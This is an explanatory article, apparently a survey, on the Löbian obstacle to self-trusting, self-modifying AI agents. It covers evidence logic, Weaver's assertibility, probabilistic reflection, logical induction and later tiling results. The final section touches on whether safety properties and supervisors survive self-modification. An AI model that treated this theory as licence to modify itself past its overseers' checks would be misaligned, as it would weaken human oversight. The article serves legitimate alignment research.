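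This looked to V_V like a problem of coordination between agents. Researchers had studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. V_V thought the only satisfactory solution was for a program to cooperate with programs it can recognise as equivalent to itself, and expected a general version to resemble UDT. Squark replied that UDT needs some way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and that if the Löbian obstacle affects this component, it also affects UDT.

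### Weaver's assertibility

CronoDAS asked whether Löb's theorem holds in intuitionistic logic, which omits the law of excluded middle ("A or not-A") and requires a proof that something exists to provide an example. The theorem does hold there, because its seven-line proof consists of implications and never uses excluded middle, and intuitionistic arithmetic meets the derivability conditions. Squark thought that the theorem fails in this logic, but that this would not help Lucy, because a constructive proof that a proof exists would have to provide that proof. CronoDAS then posted a link, and Squark admitted not having read the mathematician Nik Weaver's paper on the subject.

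The paper is Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. It uses intuitionistic logic, but its main change is to what an agent must establish before it acts. Weaver explained the idea in an interview (Muehlhauser 2014, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*) three weeks before Squark's post. In his example, an agent must know that a spaceship won't blow up before building it. A program that the agent knows to be correct reports that it has found a proof of this. The agent now knows that a proof exists, but it still has to check every line before it may build the spaceship.

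A rule that lets "there is a proof of A" license whatever A licenses is not enough. Suppose the agent proves that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if the hypothesis is false. Either safety or a proof of safety would license building the ship, and the agent knows that at least one of them holds, but it doesn't know which, so it can't build.

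Weaver adds a predicate □, where □A means that A is assertible, i.e. that a perfect rational justification for A exists. A implies □A, but the system has no axiom that □A implies A. Another axiom states that all the system's main axioms are assertible. The system can then show line by line that everything in any of its own proofs is assertible, so it proves the general statement "every theorem of this system is assertible". Löb's theorem permits this because, for each theorem s, the conclusion is □s rather than s. Under a "box rule", □A licenses any action that A licenses. The spaceship agent may then build, since both halves of its "either-or" imply that "the ship is safe" is assertible.

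The system also has a version of the step that Lucy's argument lacked. If every instance of A(n) is provable, the system derives □(for every n, A(n)). The same step without the □ would make the theory inconsistent.

The drawback is that agents act on something weaker than truth. Weaver proves from outside the system that, if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. In the related system of Weaver (2025), *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, assuming that "0 = 1" is not assertible leads to a contradiction, because of the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". Weaver interprets this to mean that one cannot rule out that "0 = 1" is assertible. If it were, everything would be assertible, and □A would license every action. An agent of this kind therefore cannot prove that its standard excludes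 anything.

Approving a successor is harder than accepting one of its theorems, because it means trusting every judgement the successor might make. One solution is to let the successor prove theorems but never act. Otherwise, an agent that accepts nine boxes in front of "the goal is achieved" can approve a successor that accepts only eight. If the successor proves the eight-box statement, that statement is provable and hence assertible, which adds the ninth box. This chain of successors eventually ends, like the descending theories of 2013. Weaver extends it forever by starting with κ boxes, where κ is a number whose value the theory never fixes, much as in parametric polymorphism. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver preferred parametric polymorphism among the available options, but felt that "something essential is missing" from the way researchers had stated the problem.

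### Logical thermodynamics

Manfred's question about desirable properties mattered most. Squark answered that in a consistent theory, theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get 0. Squark also thought that the intervals satisfy a version of P(x) = P(x and y) + P(x and not-y), but had not yet checked. Two weeks later, on 28 March 2014, Squark published a follow-up, *Logical thermodynamics*, which withdrew the last claim because Squark saw no reason to expect the identity to hold.

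The failure occurs, for example, when the only evidence is a proof of "P_min(s) ≥ 0.9". The interval for s is then [0.9, 1], so not-s should get at most 0.1. But the proof is not evidence about not-s under any of the six headings in the definition, so not-s gets [0, 1]. Evidence logic minimises the energy of each sentence separately, and nothing keeps the results consistent with each other.

The new construction starts from complete assignments that already fit together. A probability field p gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 such that:

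- p(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology of propositional logic, such as "ψ or not-ψ";
- p(not-φ) = 1 − p(φ);
- p(φ) = p(φ and ψ) + p(φ and not-ψ).

Each field has an energy E(p), which depends on the evidence, and longer pieces of evidence contribute less to it. The probability of φ is then a weighted average over all fields:

P(φ) = ∫ e^(−E(p)/T) p(φ) dp / ∫ e^(−E(p)/T) dp

Here T no longer denotes a theory but a number called the temperature. The weights have the form of the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution in physics, in which states with more energy are less probable. An average of fields satisfies the same three conditions as the fields, so the identity that failed in the first March version now holds, provided the integrals exist.

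The temperature T controls how strongly evidence counts. If two fields' energies differ by 1, the higher-energy field has about 90 per cent of the other's weight at T = 10, 37 per cent at T = 1, and less than 0.005 per cent at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, only the fields with the least energy count, and P should become the centre of that set. This gives Lucy a single number instead of an interval. If only one sentence were involved, [0.9, 1] would become 0.95.

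A positive temperature introduces logical uncertainty, which Squark wanted for cases like statements about a very distant digit of pi. The first version was meant to give probability 1 or 0 to any such statement that arithmetic can settle, however long the proof. At a positive temperature, a very long proof barely changes the energy, so the statement stays uncertain. Squark guessed that a statement propositional logic cannot break down would then get a probability close to 1/2. That can't be right for all ten statements from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", since a short proof shows that exactly one of them is true. If the averaging treats the ten alike, each should get about 1/10.

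One reader objected that P should not give a sentence a number that the agent physically cannot work out, for instance because the shortest proof takes longer to write down than the agent has. The reader also thought that long proofs would count for more than short ones because they have lower energy. Squark explained that a field with low energy gets more weight, but a proof that adds little energy hardly affects the weights. The reader then withdrew the second objection.

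On the first point, Squark answered that at a positive temperature one can ignore long evidence and still compute P to limited precision. That makes the evidence finite, but the average still runs over assignments to infinitely many sentences. Squark hoped to define the average by starting with a finite set of sentences and letting the set grow, and suggested estimating it by random sampling, as physicists do for similar sums.

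Squark called the construction a sketch and listed three things left to prove. The integrals must be well defined. The probabilities must be coherent for consistent theories at T = 0, which reduces to showing that theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get 0. And the system must overcome the Löbian obstacle for tiling agents "in some formal sense", which was the purpose of the original post. The conditions on probability fields do little to advance that proof, because they connect sentences through "and" and "not" but do not connect a "for every" sentence to its instances.

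## Comparison with probabilistic reflection and logical induction

Evidence logic failed to meet the coherence conditions that *Logical thermodynamics* takes from a 2013 technical report by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. They asked whether a coherent probability function could also represent its own values, and found that one can, to within any margin of error above zero.

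### A probability function that knows its own values

Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so Christiano added a symbol for probability instead. The function P gives a number to every sentence, including sentences that mention P. Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Its central condition, the reflection principle, applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

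If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, for instance, P assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not assign probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.7, and this imprecision avoids the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. P then assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being slightly below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to it not being below 0.3.

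The proof that such a P exists looks for a function that describes itself correctly:

1. Take the set of all coherent functions. An average of two coherent functions is coherent, so the set is convex. It is also compact, which means roughly that no limit points are missing.
2. Match each function P in the set with all the coherent functions Q that are certain of every true statement "a < P(φ) < b". At least one such Q exists, because the original axioms do not mention the symbol P and so leave its values open.
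3. A true statement of this form stays true if P changes slightly, so the matching respects limits. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some P is among its own matches.
4. This P is certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

Kakutani's theorem gives no way to compute P, and P is not computable. A program that computed P to within 0.1 would give every theorem of PA at least 0.9 and every refutable sentence at most 0.1. By a classical result, no program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences in this way. The same argument applies to every coherent function, including the one Squark hoped to get from logical thermodynamics at temperature zero.

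To avoid the liar paradox, P must also assign probability 1 to some false sentences. Let L be the sentence "P(L) < 1". If P(L) were below 1, reflection would make P assign probability 1 to "P(L) < 1", which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1, a contradiction. P(L) is therefore 1, which makes L false even though P assigns it probability 1.

The error is infinitesimally small, but because of it P must assign probability 0 to the claim "P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle". P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L) < 1, and this statement and the quoted claim together imply that P(L) = 1, which is a contradiction. Lucy could use a P that obeys the principle, but could not appeal to the principle when reasoning about Lucy2.

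### Where Löb's proof stalls

A month after the announcement, Stuart Armstrong checked whether Löb's theorem survives in such a system. Let Prov_a(A) mean that P(A) is at least 1 − a. Armstrong's versions of the derivability conditions hold for all positive a, b and c:

- If the system proves A, it proves Prov_a(A).
- It proves Prov_a(A) → Prov_c(Prov_{a+b}(A)).
- It proves Prov_a(A → B) → (Prov_b(A) → Prov_{a+b}(B)).

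The extra b in the middle condition is there because P has only approximate information about its own values. It can be arbitrarily small but never zero, and this is enough to block Löb's proof. Let B be a sentence equivalent to "if P(B) ≥ 0.90, then A". The argument that gives "if B is provable, then A" in PA now gives only something like "if P(B) ≥ 0.91, then A". B is the stronger statement, with 0.90, so the next line of the proof, which asserts B, does not follow.

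Armstrong also found that the conclusion of Löb's theorem fails for this system. The system refutes "0 = 1", so it can prove that P("0 = 1") is at most 0.1. It therefore proves "if P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.5, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. Löb's theorem would require it to prove 0 = 1, and it does not. PA, by contrast, cannot prove that a sentence it has refuted is unprovable in PA. A Lucy that reasons with P and has refuted "action a is good" could prove that Lucy2, using the same P, gives that sentence a low probability.

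Evidence logic violates the last condition, so this analysis does not apply to it. Suppose that the only evidence about A is a proof of "P_min(A) ≥ 0.9", and that A → B has a proof. Squark's definition does not turn these two proofs into evidence for B, so B's interval can remain [0, 1].

### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself. The procrastination paradox is an example that goes wrong. An infinite sequence of agents shares the goal that at least one of them presses a button, and each agent gets one turn. Let B(n) be the sentence "agent n or a later agent presses the button". Agent n presses the button only if P(B(n+1)) is below 0.9. Otherwise, it trusts its successors to press it.

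1. Suppose that P(B(n+1)) is below 0.9 for some n.
2. B(n+2) implies B(n+1), so P(B(n+2)) is below 0.9 too.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain of this, and therefore certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. But then P(B(n+1)) is 1, which contradicts line 1.
5. So P(B(n+1)) is at least 0.9 for every n, and no agent ever presses.

Every agent follows its rule correctly, but the goal is not met. P assigns probability at least 0.9 to a false sentence that no finite amount of waiting would refute.

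*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the same thing can happen with reflective oracles, a later device derived from Christiano's logic. These oracles answer questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. One reader of that post found the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs infinitely many agents. In a finite line, the last agent has nobody to rely on, so it presses the button. The reply was that even in the infinite case a human sees at once that the button has to be pressed now, so the formal system fails to capture something about human reasoning. Discounting might help. If each turn of delay cuts the value of pressing by a tenth, an agent that waits can expect at most 0.9 of what it would get by pressing now.

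A goal of the form "nothing bad ever happens" is easier to pass on to a successor than "somebody presses the button". Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes an endless sequence of theories that Christiano and Fallenstein built at a December 2013 workshop. These theories prove nothing false, unlike those in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence, but each proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound. Consistency is enough if the successor proves "no step n is bad" and a computation can check each step. If some step were bad, the successor's theory would also prove that it was, and would therefore be inconsistent. This argument does not work for "somebody presses the button".

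Christiano's logic can also lead to bad choices. One reader of the announcement considered a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1". Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B pays 5. P(G) has to be 0.1, so A is worth about 9. Yet some function P meets all the conditions and leads an updateless agent to take B. If the agent is certain not to take A, the reflection principle does not constrain probabilities conditional on taking A, so these can make A look worse than B.

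### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that P be right from the start. Its system assigns probabilities P_1, P_2, P_3, ... on successive days, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a polynomial-time program that buys and sells shares in response to the prices. It exploits the market if, across all assignments of truth values consistent with what has been proved so far, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

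Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share for every n and would pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents a share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits.

The construction is computable. Each day, it combines a growing list of traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that such prices exist, but here a program can approximate them closely enough, because only finitely many sentences need a price on any one day. The limit of the prices is coherent and therefore not computable.

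Two theorems bear directly on the Löbian obstacle, the first of which concerns consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The market thus eventually assigns high prices to PA's consistency up to proof lengths far beyond any it could check by that day. But the price of "PA is consistent" does not approach 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes this sentence, and the limiting price of any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1.

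The other theorem is called self-trust. It uses the following ingredients:

- φ_n is a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down.
- p_n is a threshold between 0 and 1, which may depend in a continuous way on the prices up to day n.
- f(n) is a day later than n, and computing it takes time at most polynomial in f(n).
- I_n is a number that indicates whether the later price P_{f(n)}(φ_n) exceeds p_n. It is 0 up to p_n, 1 above p_n + δ_n, and rises in a straight line between them, where δ_n is a small positive number that an efficient program can compute.

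Let E_n stand for the expected value according to the prices on day n, and count φ_n as 1 if true and 0 if false. The theorem states that

E_n(φ_n × I_n) ≥ p_n × E_n(I_n), up to an error that approaches 0 as n grows.

Roughly, conditional on the market later pricing φ_n above 0.9, its current probability for φ_n is about 0.9 or more. The sloping indicator, like the vagueness in Christiano's principle, avoids the liar paradox, which a sharp cut-off would bring back.

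### What Lucy would gain

Let Lucy be a logical inductor and Lucy2 the same inductor on a later day. Let φ_n be the sentence "the action that Lucy2 takes in its nth decision is good". Lucy can state φ_n without knowing what the action will be, which avoids part of the "for every action" problem in Squark's argument. If Lucy2 acts only when it assigns φ_n a probability above 0.9, then, for large n, Lucy expects such actions to be good at least about nine times in ten.

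The theorem does not guarantee that any particular decision is sound, because the error disappears only in the long run and the bounds on how fast are poor. If Lucy thinks it very unlikely that Lucy2 will be confident, both sides of the inequality are close to zero and she learns almost nothing from it. The theorem also covers only an inductor's own later prices, so it does not apply to Kurt, who runs a separate program. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm makes no decisions and wastes computing resources.

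Logical induction does not justify the step from "each action is good" to "all actions are good" either. Under logical induction, the consistency of PA is a counterexample to Squark's guess about general sentences whose instances are all provable. PA proves every instance, but the probability assigned to the general sentence does not converge to 1.

| | Evidence logic | Probabilistic reflection | Logical induction |
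|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | By definition | By a fixed-point theorem | By an explicit algorithm |
| Computability | Only if one ignores long evidence | None | Each day's prices, but not their limit |
| Coherence | No | Yes | In the limit |
| Self-knowledge | No theorem | Certain of every open interval around each of its values | Knows its current prices to within an error that shrinks over time |
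| Inconsistent theories | Gives usable probabilities | Outside its scope | Learns to recognise them, but cannot work from one |
| Theorem on trusting successors | None | None, and the button is a counterexample | Self-trust, for its own later prices in the long run |

In the table, evidence logic has an advantage only in its ability to handle inconsistent theories. Squark wanted this ability for updateless decision theory, but later counterexamples to judging counterfactuals by proof length have made it less valuable.

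### Self-trust since 2014

In addition to using evidence logic, Squark returned to parametric polymorphism, the 2013 remedy with the unspecified number κ, in a follow-up to a post of 22 March 2014. Squark was then trying to define a formula that scores how intelligently a program pursues a goal, and needed one that would not penalise programs for trusting their descendants.

The most direct continuation came from Demski, working with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes Demski's project, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's 2025 paper sketches tiling theorems for updateless agents that maximise expected utility. An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of updateless decision theory, chooses its whole policy at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the pay-off, modifying itself is worth exactly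 as much as behaving the same way without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent never has to trust a later self, because it has already made every decision.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to predict its other choices. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be red with a probability above two thirds, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, even though two greens would pay the most. Demski's theorem assumes that such cases do not arise and that each self-modification changes only one later choice. The agent then prefers to leave that choice open, or is indifferent between leaving it open and fixing it now, if it expects "whichever action I later find best" to be worth at least as much as the best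 action it could name today.

The paper calls this last assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", rather strong and almost a violation of the Vingean principle. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. Christiano's logic could make the agent's reasoning about itself rigorous, but it is not computable. Logical induction is computable but fits badly with updateless agents. Those agents consult their earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, and its guarantees all concern later prices.

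One remedy the paper proposes, from Martín Soto, is to require an agent that believes "for every x, φ(x)" to believe each instance too. Lucy's argument needed a rule in the opposite direction.

Demski's next idea, which Scott Garrabrant had suggested after a talk, was to let instances of the agent communicate. In working notes on GitHub, abramdemski (2025) reports that the first informal proof sketch was wrong and that several formal drafts followed.

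The unsigned manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the troublesome assumption. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. For agents built on logical inductors, the manuscript derives, under further conditions, that the average error over all rounds approaches zero. However, the average can approach zero even if the agent occasionally errs badly. An agent that erred badly only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would do so 20 times in the first million rounds, and a single irreversible self-modification in one of those rounds could do the damage. The manuscript also leaves open the case of an agent that builds a successor with its own inductor.

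Papers from 2026 still treat the obstacle as a limit on self-improving AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls probabilistic reflection a partial solution and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. Others start from undecidability, the fact that no single algorithm can answer certain questions about all programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies undecidability to checking a proposed modification against the agent that would adopt it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that, for a broad class of self-modifying systems, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Adding a supervisor does not help if the supervisor also modifies itself, because the same theorem then applies to it.

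These results are about checking every possible program, but Lucy can choose a successor that is easy to verify and reject the rest. Löb's theorem is harder to avoid this way, because it applies even to an exact copy of Lucy.
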